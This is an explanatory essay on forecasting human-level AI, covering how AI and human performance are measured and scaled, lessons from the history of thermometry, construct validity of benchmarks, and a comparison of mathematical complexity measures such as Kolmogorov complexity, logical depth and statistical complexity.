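# Complexity, emergence and the measurement of cognition in forecasts of human-level AI

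## What must be measured before human-level AI can be forecast?

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that matches human cognitive performance. Forecasts of its arrival differ partly because researchers have not agreed on which kinds of performance it must match, or which humans to compare it with. To estimate a date, some forecasters survey experts, while others extend past trends in the computing power used to train AI systems or in benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers.

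Any method of forecasting a date for human-level AI requires four things: a quantity that someone has measured in AI systems, a measurement of the same quantity in humans, a trend in the AI values, and a threshold, meaning the human value that counts as a match. Expert surveys require them too, since each respondent has to settle all four privately. In the simplest case, AI scores rise along a straight line and the wait is (H − A) / g years, where A is the best AI score today, g is the gain per year and H is the threshold.

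*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) provides an empirical estimate of g. It combines the results of many benchmarks into one capability scale, on which the best models gained about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Extending that line gives a score of about 4.4 units in October 2028, but dating human-level AI also requires placing humans on the same scale. If, for illustration, the threshold were 2 units above today's best model, the wait would be 3.6 years, or 3.0 to 4.4 years across the confidence interval.

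The human measurement is often the weakest of the four. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, argues that a human baseline should specify who took part and how expert they were, and should give people and machines matched tools and time. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) objects to comparisons based on crowd-sourced samples. It instead uses language models to rate the difficulty of questions from tests such as the PISA school survey, and then to extrapolate from the people who sat a test to a wider population. Where the extrapolations could be checked against individual records, the best ones had low errors, though the human side of the comparison would still rest partly on a model's estimate.

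A forecaster must also choose a variable to plot the trend against, usually calendar time or training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a system). Plotting against compute requires systems with both a compute figure and a score. Costa looked for such pairs in a curated sample of 62 systems. Of these, 43 had a compute estimate and 26 had a time horizon, a score based on the length of the tasks that a system can complete, but only seven had both. Developers of closed models mostly withhold their compute figures, and the open models in the sample had no time horizons. This lack of paired data weakens forecasts based on compute, but forecasters can still plot a trend against release dates.

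Forecasters choose the threshold for "human-level", and that choice can change the forecast date by years even when everyone accepts the measurements. For example, chess programs could beat most human players long before IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion in 1997.

### Cognition, complexity and emergence

The quantity to be measured is cognition, the processes by which a system perceives, learns, remembers, reasons and decides. Fulbright (2022), in *On Measuring Cognition and Cognitive Augmentation*, describes a cognitive process as one that turns data, information or knowledge into a more valuable form, and concedes that the field has no well-grounded metric for cognition in either humans or machines. Researchers also disagree about what to measure. An essay in the magazine *The Point* describes a workshop on measuring AI at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complexity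 science. One professor there refused to count completing tasks as intelligence unless the system could also choose its tasks as a human can.

Complexity is a common candidate for the missing quantity. In ordinary use, a thing is complex if it has many interacting parts and nobody can briefly describe or predict the whole. Emergence occurs when a system has properties that its parts lack. For example, a traffic jam can travel backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. The essay in The Point uses a stronger definition, in which nobody could have predicted the behaviour of the whole from any single component. The traffic jam meets the first definition even if someone predicted it.

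Writers apply the word "complex" to a system (such as a brain or an artificial neural network), to the system's behaviour, and to the task it faces. The complexity of any one of these is not a reliable guide to the complexity of the others.

A cellular automaton is a very simple system, a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1 and all update together by one fixed rule. In rule 30, a cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours, so a table of eight entries specifies the entire program. Starting from a single 1, the rows run 1, 111, 11001, 1101111, 110010001, and much of the pattern soon looks like noise. Fulbright recounts that Stephen Wolfram sorted automata into four classes by their behaviour, one of which consists of rules like this whose patterns grow increasingly random.

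A complex system can also produce simple behaviour. When a person hums one steady note, a brain with tens of billions of neurons produces a sound with almost no structure. Similarly, a difficult task may require only a simple response. Determining whether White can force a win from a given chess position may require searching an astronomical number of continuations, but the answer is just yes or no. Counting neurons therefore measures the system, while an exam measures success at tasks, and a forecaster needs an additional argument to infer one from the other.

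### Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity

Many attempts to quantify complexity build on one of two mathematical ideas. The first, Shannon entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, is the average uncertainty, in bits, about the outcome of a random variable. If the outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits because its outcome is easier to predict, and a two-headed coin has 0 bits.

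Whereas entropy describes the source of a message, Kolmogorov complexity describes one particular string of symbols. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. A program of one short line can print 01 repeated 500,000 times, which is a string of a million digits. If the million digits come from flips of a fair coin, the shortest program will almost certainly be about as long as the string, because it has to contain the digits more or less verbatim. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter than n bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have a program that much shorter than itself.

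Neither number measures cognition as it stands. Fulbright objects that sorting is useful mental work, yet it reduces information as measured by entropy. For example, a well-shuffled pack of 52 cards has about 226 bits of uncertainty about its order, while a sorted pack has none.

### Ranking and measuring

Even a quantity that everyone accepted might not support a forecast, because the information a number carries depends on the type of scale. The psychologist S. S. Stevens published the standard classification of scales in 1946, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains it. A nominal scale only classifies, as in sorting AI models by architecture, an example from *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An ordinal scale ranks, as the Mohs scale does for the hardness of minerals from 1 to 10, but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal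 the step from 8 to 9. An interval scale, such as Celsius, has equal units but an arbitrary zero. A ratio scale, such as the kelvin scale, has equal units and a true zero, so "twice as much" is meaningful.

Extrapolation needs more than a ranking. Suppose that the best AI system scored 10 in 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026, and that humans score 60. If these scores only rank performance, their squares or square roots would work equally well, because they keep the same order. The table shows the original scores, their squares and their square roots, each extrapolated from 2026 at its average yearly gain.

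| Scores used | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Human | Average yearly gain | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 10 | 2029 |
| Squared | 100 | 400 | 900 | 3,600 | 400 | about 2033 |
| Square root | 3.16 | 4.47 | 5.48 | 7.75 | 1.16 | about 2028 |

Other order-preserving changes to the scores could produce any date after 2026. A scale with equal units rules out such changes and allows only those like the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, which multiplies every score by one constant and adds another. The added constant cancels in H − A, and the multiplier cancels when H − A is divided by g, so the forecast date does not change. A forecast of steady percentage growth also needs a true zero, because adding a constant to every score changes all the percentages.

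Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, considers this problem of scale much less widely recognised than the lack of an agreed definition of intelligence. In his example, chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and on that measure the same progress is exponential. Both scales describe the same past games, and they give the same date for any future level of play if the forecaster converts the curve along with the scale. The forecasts differ only if the forecaster extends a straight line on each scale instead. Choosing a scale and extending a straight line on it therefore assumes that progress will stay linear on that scale. A long and steady record can support this assumption even if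 nobody can show that the scale's units are equal.

The same difficulty arises with real data. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds a price index for AI services on a capability scale, then refits the scale without six of the ten benchmarks that anchor it. The two versions ranked 496 models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but this agreement did not fix the distances between the models' scores. The estimated effect of capability on price fell by half in the median case.

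Some researchers try to build better units from the start. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) argues that AI tests should aim for ratio scales and designs its own so that zero means no demand. But its raters assign whole-number levels from 0 to 5, so it is still an assumption that the steps are equal. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) describes a way to check whether a scale is a ratio scale. If it is, abilities measured with two different reference machines should be proportional, as temperatures in kelvin and rankine are.

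This raises an older dispute about whether mental attributes have equal units at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Joel Michell accuses psychologists of assuming that such attributes are quantities without seriously testing the assumption. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh reply that psychologists test it indirectly, by fitting a statistical model that treats ability and difficulty as quantities and that people's answers can contradict. Their reply seems fair as far as it goes, but it means that equal units have to be established separately for each test.

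### The thermometer before the theory of heat

Measuring temperature raised the same difficulties. According to *Activation and Alignment* (2026), Galileo built a thermoscope around 1593 that showed warming and cooling but had no scale, and the physician Santorio Santorio added numbers around 1610. People then measured temperature for more than two centuries without knowing what it was. John Waterston proposed in 1843, according to lecture notes from NYU, that temperature is proportional to the mass of molecules times the square of their speed.

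Early thermometers did not measure temperature well. One from 1754, shown in slides from BIPM, the international bureau of weights and measures, carries 18 different scales. Fixed points such as the freezing and boiling of water helped, but they did not determine how to space the degrees in between. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU notes, reproduces a comparison from Hasok Chang's history of the subject. Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water all agreed at 0 and 100, but when the mercury one read 50 degrees, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one read 26. The instruments ranked the tabulated temperatures identically but disagreed about the intervals between them. Finding out which liquid expands evenly with temperature would already require a trustworthy thermometer.

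In the 1840s, the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault avoided this circularity by trusting a type of thermometer only if instruments of that type agreed with one another. Granados Mateo recounts in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass diverged by more than 5 degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of one another. This did not prove the air thermometer correct, but it gave Regnault a good reason to prefer it.

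Thermometry shows that a useful measure can precede its theory, but it is less certain how far this example applies to cognition. Thomas Kuhn held that good measurement in physics usually follows an accepted theory. *History of 'temperature'* (2020) finds that the thermometer's invention had little effect on the concept of temperature, which suggests that an instrument alone may not clarify what it measures. Thermometry also began with instruments that largely agreed on how to rank temperatures. For intelligence, Ord notes, researchers would have to agree on how to weight different abilities before they could put all AI systems in a single order.

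### Construct validity

Regnault's test could show that thermometers agreed with each other, but not that they measured temperature. Psychologists face the same problem with every test of an attribute they cannot observe directly. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the property it is said to measure. An arithmetic test in English, given to a child who reads only Polish, yields a consistent score but has poor construct validity, because it mostly measures English.

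Researchers can check in several ways whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the property it is meant to measure. The checks in *Measuring what Matters* (2025) include whether the tasks represent all the important aspects of the property, and whether scores correlate with tests of similar properties and only with those. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) favours Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's 1955 account, in which a property gets its meaning from a network of lawful relations to other properties and to observations. On that view, validating a reasoning test requires at least a rough theory of how reasoning relates to other things.

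Benchmark designers often skip this work. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a systematic review of 445 benchmarks for large language models, in which more than half used a contested definition of the property being measured or did not define it, and slightly less than half had no validation. When scores on such a benchmark rise steeply, forecasters still need separate evidence that reasoning, or cognition, is improving.

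Some forecasters measure complexity to predict human-level AI. They compare machines with the complexity of the brain, or define intelligence by the complexity of the problems a system can solve. Others compare people and machines on the same tasks without referring to complexity. Does the lack of an agreed account of complexity block forecasts of human-level AI in general, or only those that depend on measuring it?

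## What do the main measures of complexity measure?

A forecast based on complexity needs a way to measure it. The physicist Seth Lloyd listed more than forty measures in 2001. The six below are among the most discussed. According to Shalizi's *Quantitative Complexity Measures* (2010), a measure should give low values to objects that follow a simple rule and to plain noise, and high values to systems with many varied and strongly interacting parts. The value should also have implications for something else.

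### Entropy rate and Kolmogorov complexity

The entropy rate extends Shannon entropy from one outcome to a sequence. For symbols X₁, X₂ and so on, it is h = lim (1/n) H(X₁…Xₙ) as n grows, the average uncertainty per symbol. If the statistics of the process stay the same over time, h is also the uncertainty about the next symbol for someone who has seen all the previous ones. In the string 010101…, half the digits are 1s, so a digit picked at random has an entropy of 1 bit. But anyone who has seen the previous digit can predict the next, so the entropy rate is 0.

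The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a reference machine U output x, or K(x) = min{ℓ(p) : U(p) = x}, where ℓ(p) is the length of program p. Shalizi puts the complexity of a string of ten billion 0s at no more than about 34 bits plus a constant, mostly to state the number of repetitions. Changing the reference machine changes K by no more than the length of a program that translates between the two machines. This difference hardly matters for a very long string, but it can reverse the ranking of two short ones.

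Kolmogorov complexity and entropy rate both give their highest values to noise. They are closely related, because the average Kolmogorov complexity per symbol of a stationary process approaches its entropy rate as the string gets longer. In his online notebook *Complexity Measures* (1999), Shalizi concludes that Kolmogorov complexity identifies what is random rather than what is complicated. He jokes that writers on the subject always present it and then set it aside as useless in practice.

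### Effective complexity

Gell-Mann and Lloyd define an object's effective complexity as the length of a highly compressed description of its regularities. This measure excludes the object's accidental features, so applying it requires a rule for separating them from the regularities.

Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, make such a rule exact. They treat an explanation of a string x as a probability distribution E over strings. The explanation has a description length K(E) and leaves an uncertainty H(E) about which string will occur. A good explanation makes x a typical outcome, with a probability not much below 2^(−H(E)), and keeps the sum of the two quantities close to K(x). The effective complexity is the description length of the simplest good explanation:

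ℰ(x) = min{K(E) : x is typical of E, and K(E) + H(E) ≤ K(x) + Δ}

Here Δ is a small allowance. Suppose that x records a million flips of a fair coin. One explanation specifies x digit by digit, which takes about a million bits and leaves no uncertainty. Another explanation is that every string of a million digits was equally likely. It leaves a million bits of uncertainty, but its description only has to state the length of the string, which takes about 20 bits. Both explanations have about the same total, and the second is far simpler, so the effective complexity of x is only about 20 bits. Ay and colleagues prove that an incompressible string of n digits has an effective complexity of at most about log₂ n. Marcolli's *Notions of Complexity and Information* gives the value for a completely random sequence as zero, a slight simplification that ignores the bits needed to state the length.

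Ay and colleagues prove that for every length n there is a string with an effective complexity close to n. Such a string must also be almost incompressible, since its effective complexity cannot exceed K(x) by more than Δ.

The result depends on choices that the definition leaves open. If Δ is large enough, every string becomes simple. An observer can also insist that certain features are regularities. In an example from the same paper, a physicist considers it important that the fine-structure constant is close to 1/137 and accepts only theories that explain this. That physicist will tend to find the universe more complex than a colleague who treats the value as an accident. Wiesner and Ladyman (2019) conclude in *Measuring complexity* that the measure is impractical for something like a rain forest, because nobody has specified the collection of possible forests it should be considered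 typical of.

### Logical depth

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. Charles Bennett's logical depth measures this time instead. The idea starts from Occam's razor. *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) explains that if a program could itself be shortened by s bits, then as an explanation of its output it contains s bits of ad hoc assumptions. The most plausible explanations of a string are therefore its shortest programs or ones nearly as short. The logical depth of x is the running time T of the fastest such program:

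D(x) = min{T(p) : ℓ(p) ≤ K(x) + s, U(p) = x}

Without the allowance s, a string might count as deep only because its shortest program is one bit shorter than a much faster one.

Wiesner and Ladyman illustrate depth with a protein. One program simply prints the positions of the protein's electrons and nuclei, so it runs quickly but is very long. A much shorter program calculates the structure from quantum chemistry but takes a long time to run. The protein is deep because the short program is slow. A checkerboard is shallow because a short loop prints it quickly, and a random pattern is shallow because its shortest program is little more than a copy of the pattern. *Quantum information science and complex quantum systems* gives the example of a fern, which has high depth because its simple explanation takes a long time to run.

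Bennett rejected the ability to carry out any computation as a criterion for complexity. A system with that ability can produce behaviour as complex as any that a digital computer can simulate, but the criterion does not distinguish systems that have produced such behaviour from those that only could, whereas logical depth applies to what a system has produced.

Depth depends on the machine even more than Kolmogorov complexity does. A translation program adds a fixed number of bits to a program's length, but its effect on the running time can vary. *Quantum information science and complex quantum systems* describes a list of prime factors that is deep for a classical computer and shallow for a quantum one.

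Effective complexity and logical depth are connected. Ay and colleagues prove that a string whose effective complexity exceeds a certain threshold must have astronomically large logical depth, while below that threshold the depth can be arbitrarily small.

### Thermodynamic depth

In 1988, Lloyd and Heinz Pagels proposed a measure of an object's history that does not refer to computer programs. Crutchfield and Shalizi, in *Thermodynamic Depth of Causal States*, quote its purpose as a "measure of how hard it is to put something together". For an object in state s, the thermodynamic depth is

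𝒟(s) = −k Σ Pr(history | s) ln Pr(history | s)

The sum covers every sequence of earlier states that could have led to s, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which only sets the units. Lloyd and Pagels stated that depth is zero for processes that are completely random or totally ordered. They argued that salt crystals and gases at equilibrium are shallow, while the self-assembly of protein complexes is deep.

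Crutchfield and Shalizi show that the formula does not behave this way. Adding one earlier step to the history increases the depth by the uncertainty about that step, given all the later ones. For a long history, this increase approaches the entropy rate of the reversed process, which equals the ordinary entropy rate if the process is stationary. Repeated coin flips therefore gain one bit of depth per flip, the fastest growth possible for a process with two outcomes. Wiesner and Ladyman agree that the measure was intended to capture history but measures disorder.

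Lloyd and Pagels could reach the opposite conclusion because they did not define what counts as a state. The depth is zero if an observer puts everything into a single state, and it can grow as large as desired if the observer splits each state into many equally likely ones. Crutchfield and Shalizi argue that the original examples relied on states chosen to give the expected answers. Crutchfield helped invent a rival measure, but his proof with Shalizi relies only on standard identities for entropy, not on that measure.

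### Statistical complexity

Statistical complexity, the rival measure, is the amount of memory that the smallest optimal predictor of a process needs. Peter Grassberger introduced it in 1986 as "true measure complexity", and Crutchfield and Karl Young developed their version in 1989. *Predictability, complexity and learning* identifies the two versions as the same quantity.

To calculate it, one first groups together all the pasts that give the same probabilities for the future. Each group is a causal state, although Wiesner and Ladyman point out that the name does not imply causation in any strict sense. An optimal predictor can forget everything about the past except which causal state the process is in. The statistical complexity is the Shannon entropy of these states:

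C = −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s)

Crutchfield and Shalizi prove that no other grouping of pasts predicts the future better, and that any equally predictive grouping needs at least as much memory.

Take a process that never emits two 0s in a row and otherwise flips a fair coin. After a 1, the next digit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. After a 0, the next digit must be 1. Earlier digits make no difference, so there are two causal states, "after a 1" and "after a 0", with long-run probabilities a and b. The process reaches "after a 0" only from "after a 1", and only half of the time, so b = a/2. Since a + b = 1, it follows that a = 2/3 and b = 1/3. The statistical complexity is then

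C = −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.390 + 0.528 = 0.918 bits.

The next digit carries 1 bit of uncertainty after a 1 and none after a 0, so the entropy rate is (2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 0) = 2/3 bit per digit.

### Four strings compared

The following table ranks strings of a million binary digits on four of the measures, with 1 as the most complex. "No double 0" refers to the process just described.

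| String | Entropy rate (bits per digit) | Kolmogorov complexity (bits) | Statistical complexity (bits) | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating 0 and 1 | 0 (rank 4) | at most about 20 plus a small constant (rank 4) | 1 (rank 1) | low (joint 2) |
| Fair coin flips | 1 (joint 1) | about 1,000,000 (rank 1) | 0 (joint 3) | low (joint 2) |
| Digits of π | 1, from digit counts (joint 1) | at most about 20 plus a larger constant (rank 3) | 0, from digit counts (joint 3) | higher (rank 1) |
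| No double 0 | 2/3 (rank 3) | about 667,000 (rank 2) | 0.918 (rank 2) | low (joint 2) |

To predict the alternating string, a predictor must remember whether the last digit was 0 or 1. The string therefore has two equally likely causal states, and remembering the current one takes 1 bit. With coin flips, every past leads to the same prediction, so there is only one causal state and nothing to remember.

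The digits of π do not come from a random process, and Feldman (2006) uses them as a puzzle in *Some Thoughts on Complexity Measures*. An observer who counts how often each block of digits occurs will find an entropy rate of 1, the same as for coin flips, and a statistical complexity of 0. (Nobody has proved that all blocks of the same length occur equally often in the long run, but the known digits look that way.) However, a fairly short program can produce any number of digits. Shalizi bounds the Kolmogorov complexity of the first n digits at g + log₂ n, where g is a constant that covers the program for π.

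The π string has the greatest logical depth of the four because its short program has to calculate the digits. The program for the alternating string only runs a loop, the one for the coin flips only copies them, and the one for the string without double 0s only decodes a compressed list. The depth of π is still modest, since an ordinary computer can calculate a million digits quickly. The ranking also assumes that nobody will find an equally short program that produces the digits of π about as fast as a loop prints 0s and 1s.

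Three of the four strings come first on at least one measure, and the entropy rate and statistical complexity rank the four in exactly opposite orders. With digits as its states, thermodynamic depth grows at the entropy rate, so it gives the same ranking as the first column. Effective complexity is low for all four strings, because each has a short description once the accidental digits are set aside. That seems reasonable, but it hardly distinguishes between them.

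A forecaster who plotted "complexity" over time could therefore get a rising or a falling line from the same data, depending on the measure. For example, a process that changed from coin flips to strict alternation would lose entropy but gain statistical complexity.

### Does complexity peak between order and randomness?

Many researchers have wanted a measure of complexity that is low for both perfect order and pure noise, and high in between. Crutchfield wrote in 1994 that ideal random processes have zero statistical complexity, that simple periodic processes have low values, and that complex processes arise between these extremes. The inventors of effective complexity likewise claimed that it can be high only between order and randomness. Wiesner and Ladyman dispute both claims and argue that the two measures rise steadily with order.

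Their argument about statistical complexity assumes a fixed number of causal states. Entropy is then highest when all the states are equally likely, as they are in a perfectly periodic sequence with one state per position in the cycle. Random deviations generally make the states unequally likely and lower the value, as in the example above, where strict alternation scores 1 bit and the sequence with some randomness scores 0.918 bits. Longer cycles score higher. A sequence that repeats every 1,000 digits and needs 1,000 equally likely states scores log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, even though it contains no randomness. Crutchfield was right that simple periodic processes score low, but this is because their cycles are short.

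However, statistical complexity consistently tracks the memory needed for prediction, which does not rise with every kind of order. Suppose that the process without double 0s emits a 0 after a 1 only one time in ten, instead of half the time. The string is now mostly 1s and easier to predict, with an entropy rate of about 0.43 bits instead of 0.67. Its statistical complexity also falls, from 0.918 to about 0.44 bits. Wiesner and Ladyman correctly locate the maximum for a given number of states, but their argument does not show that statistical complexity rises whenever predictability increases.

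The disagreement about effective complexity depends partly on what "order" means. Wiesner and Ladyman argue that replacing regular digits with random ones removes regularities and so lowers the effective complexity. This is convincing if order means the amount of regularity that a description has to cover. But if order means having a short description, the measure's inventors are right that total order scores low. A string of a million 0s, for example, is perfectly ordered in the ordinary sense, and its regularities take only a few words to describe.

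Feldman tested the idea of a peak on several families of systems by comparing the entropy rate with excess entropy, the information that a process's past gives about its future. Statistical complexity can never be lower than excess entropy. In the logistic equation, a simple formula that produces cycles or chaos depending on one setting, excess entropy was highest when the entropy rate was zero. The plots for other families had different shapes, and he concluded that no universal curve relates complexity to entropy.

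Multiplying a measure of order by a measure of disorder, for instance h × (1 − h), also guarantees a peak between complete order and complete disorder. This formula gives 2/9 to the string without double 0s and 0 to the other three, so yet another string scores highest. Feldman objects that such formulas lack a clear interpretation and give zero to every system with no entropy, however intricate its structure.

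### What can be calculated from real data?

No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. This is a contradiction, because no program shorter than a million bits can print that string.

The length of any program that prints a string is still an upper limit on the string's complexity, but it is hard to rule out a shorter program. Some candidates will run for a very long time, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which of them will eventually stop. Effective complexity and logical depth have the same problem because their definitions include K. Thermodynamic depth has a practical problem instead. *Complexity Measures* notes that measuring it would require tracing an object's possible histories back to the beginning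 of time.

Compression programs offer a partial substitute. The Lempel-Ziv method, published in 1977, reads a string from left to right and replaces any stretch that has occurred before with a pointer to the earlier copy. For 0101010101, it can store the first two digits and an instruction to copy eight more, each from two places back. The combined length of the compressed file and the program that unpacks it is an upper limit on the string's Kolmogorov complexity.

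That limit can be very loose. Lempel-Ziv compression works by finding repetition, and the known digits of π do not repeat in any way it can use, so it would leave a million binary digits of π at roughly a million bits, although a short program can generate them. For a long string from a stationary random process, the compressed length per digit approaches the entropy rate. A researcher who reports the "Kolmogorov complexity" of a brain recording from the size of a compressed file has therefore measured something closer to its entropy rate.

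Researchers have estimated the entropy rate directly from real data. Wiesner and Ladyman describe a 1997 experiment that recorded the electrical spikes of a motion-sensitive neuron in a fly's visual system, with and without a controlled visual stimulus. The experimenters interpreted the difference in entropy as the reduction in disorder when the stimulus was present.

Researchers have also calculated statistical complexity for protein configurations, atmospheric turbulence and cellular automata, and Shalizi and two colleagues applied the same method to recordings from rat neurons. Wiesner and Ladyman's own remark that the computational measures are "not implementable in practice or even in principle" is therefore too strong for statistical complexity, though it is fair for effective complexity and logical depth.

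Even when a complexity measure can be calculated, its value may depend on how the system is measured. Crutchfield and Shalizi use the chaotic logistic equation, in which each value x is followed by 4x(1 − x), and record only whether x is above or below a cut-off. With the cut-off at 1/2, the record looks like a series of coin flips and has a statistical complexity of 0. With the cut-off at about 0.85, the same system has infinitely many causal states and a statistical complexity of about 2.71 bits. To compare a brain with a language model in this way, researchers would first have to decide what to record from each, and that decision could determine which one came out as more complex.

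### Meaning, usefulness and success

None of the six measures takes account of what an object means or whether it is useful. Swapping every 0 and 1 in a text file makes ordinary software display gibberish, but it leaves the entropy rate and statistical complexity unchanged, and it changes the Kolmogorov complexity by at most the few bits needed to describe the swap. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, distinguish "meaningful" from random information, but they use "meaningful" to mean structural, so a well-structured paragraph qualifies whether its statements are true or false.

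The measures also do not show how well a program achieves a goal. A programmer can turn a chess program that looks for the best move into one that looks for the worst by reversing a few comparisons. The two programs have almost the same length and can take about the same time to choose a move from a given position, so an observer has to know the aim of chess and check the results to tell them apart. For the same reason, definitions of intelligence that use Kolmogorov complexity need a separate measure of success, such as a reward.

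A complexity measure could still help a forecaster if it reliably predicted performance, even if it isn't defined in terms of goals. Temperature, for example, is useful because it predicts when water will boil. But Shalizi complains in *Complexity Measures* that researchers almost never relate these quantities to any other variable. Until they establish such a relation for cognition, forecasters can't use a rise in a system's measured complexity to estimate how much better it will perform.

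## Why is there no accepted taxonomy of complexity?

A taxonomy of complexity sorts kinds of complexity, or measures of it, by a stated principle. If researchers agreed on one, a forecaster could look up which measure suits a brain or an AI system. Researchers have proposed taxonomies since the 1940s, but none is generally accepted, partly because the best-known proposals sort different things.

### Five ways of sorting complexity

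The mathematician Warren Weaver, in his 1948 essay *Science and Complexity*, sorted scientific problems by how many variables they have and how those variables relate to one another. Physicists can calculate the path of one billiard ball and, with more effort, of two or three. With ten or fifteen balls the calculation becomes unmanageable, but with millions it gets easier again, because statistics gives reliable averages. Weaver called problems with millions of independent variables problems of disorganised complexity. Problems of organised complexity have a moderate number of variables that depend on one another, so averages do not help. One of his examples was what determines the price of wheat.

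In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of AI, argued that complex systems are usually hierarchies. Their subsystems have subsystems of their own, and the parts of a subsystem interact more strongly with each other than with the rest of the system. He explained why with a story about two watchmakers, whose watches have 1,000 parts and who lose whatever they are assembling when they are interrupted. One assembles each watch in a single run. The other builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. If each attempt to add a piece has a 1% chance of being interrupted, the first needs about 2.3 million attempts per watch on average, and the second about 1,200. Simon inferred that hierarchical systems evolve far more quickly than non-hierarchical systems of the same size.

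In 1984, Stephen Wolfram sorted the rules of cellular automata into four classes by the patterns they produce. In class 1, the cells all settle into the same state. In class 2, they form stable or repeating patterns. In class 3, they form patterns that look like noise, as in rule 30. Class 4 rules produce local structures that move and collide, and one of them, rule 110, can carry out any computation if it starts from a suitable row of cells. Rule 110 is no longer than rule 30, so the length of a rule does not determine its class. Wolfram judged the classes largely by eye. In 1988, Karel Culik and Sheng Yu defined the classes formally and proved that no algorithm can find the class of every automaton.

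Seth Lloyd's 2001 list groups measures of complexity by what they measure. Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity measure how hard something is to describe. Logical depth and thermodynamic depth measure how hard it is to create. Effective complexity, statistical complexity and mutual information (the information that a system's parts share) measure degree of organisation. The groups overlap. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 249*, Lloyd mentions thermodynamic depth as a measure of effort, but also among measures that combine effort with length of description. He also warns that a billion identical bits have a lot of mutual information, although nobody would call them complex.

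Wiesner and Ladyman instead sort the features of complex systems into conditions and products. The five conditions are many elements, many interactions, disorder, feedback, and an openness to the environment that keeps the system out of equilibrium. The eight products include self-organisation, nestedness, memory and adaptive behaviour. A complex system has all five conditions and at least one product. Some products, such as memory and adaptive behaviour, occur only in living or functional systems. They also distinguish the order of a system from the order it produces. In a beehive, the division of labour among the bees is the order of the system, and the honeycomb is order that the system produces.

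These five schemes classify different things (problems, structures, patterns, measures and features), so a researcher could use all of them without contradiction. But they sometimes differ on what counts as complex. Weaver's disorganised complexity includes a gas in a sealed container, while the same gas at equilibrium does not meet Wiesner and Ladyman's conditions. The schemes also differ on whether complexity comes in degrees. Standish (2008), in *Concept and Definition of Complexity*, points out that people call an ecosystem complex and a pendulum simple, as if these were two kinds of thing, but also call a human more complex than a nematode worm.

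### Why have researchers not agreed?

One explanation is that complexity consists of several features that vary independently, so no measure captures them all. Standish shows this with simple counts. A car has more parts than a bicycle and seems more complex, but a pile of sand has more parts than either. Counting only distinct parts solves the sand problem, but it gives a shopping list the same complexity as a Shakespeare play if the list uses all 26 letters. Counting connections also fails, because a fully connected network is no more complex than one with no connections.

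A single number can describe a bundle of features if they rise and fall together. Clothing sizes work because tall people usually have long arms. But if Wiesner and Ladyman's thirteen features all came in degrees and varied independently, one of two randomly chosen systems would score higher on all thirteen in only about one in 4,096 comparisons (2 × (1/2)¹³). In the rest, the ranking would depend on how the features were weighted.

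The evidence from biology is mixed. Standish reports that John Bonner and Daniel McShea used proxies for the complexity of organisms, such as body size and the number of cell types, and argued that these follow the same trend where figures exist for the same organism. Standish thinks the method works best within a single line of descent, such as the trilobites. But *Criteria for Conceptual and Operational Notions of Complexity* (Chu, 2008) quotes McShea as writing that the question of whether a human is more complex overall than a trilobite "seems unanswerable in principle". So these proxies may vary together among close relatives without giving an overall ranking of distant ones. The problem is likely to be worse when comparing a human brain with a language model, because they are less alike than a human and a trilobite.

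Another explanation is that every measure of complexity depends on the observer's choices. In Standish's account, an observer groups together all the descriptions that mean the same thing to them. The complexity of a description is then −log₂ of its group's share of all possible descriptions. For example, 20 coin flips can come out in 1,048,576 ways. For an observer who treats every sequence as different, each one has a complexity of 20 bits. For an observer who only counts heads, the 184,756 sequences with exactly ten heads all mean the same thing, so each has a complexity of about 2.5 bits. A run of 20 heads has a complexity of 20 bits for both observers, because it is the only sequence in its group, but only the second observer considers it far more complex than a typical sequence.

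The observer's resources can also matter. Newton's equations for the Earth, Moon and Sun contain the same information as an almanac of tide tables. Standish imagines a sailor who will spend only five minutes on a calculation. That is too little time to work out the tides from the equations with pencil and paper, so for that sailor the two are not equivalent and the almanac is more complex. A fast computer would remove the difference. In the interview, Lloyd makes a similar point about purpose. To calculate the effective complexity of a gut bacterium, a researcher must first decide which of its functions matter, and an ecologist might choose differently from a biochemist.

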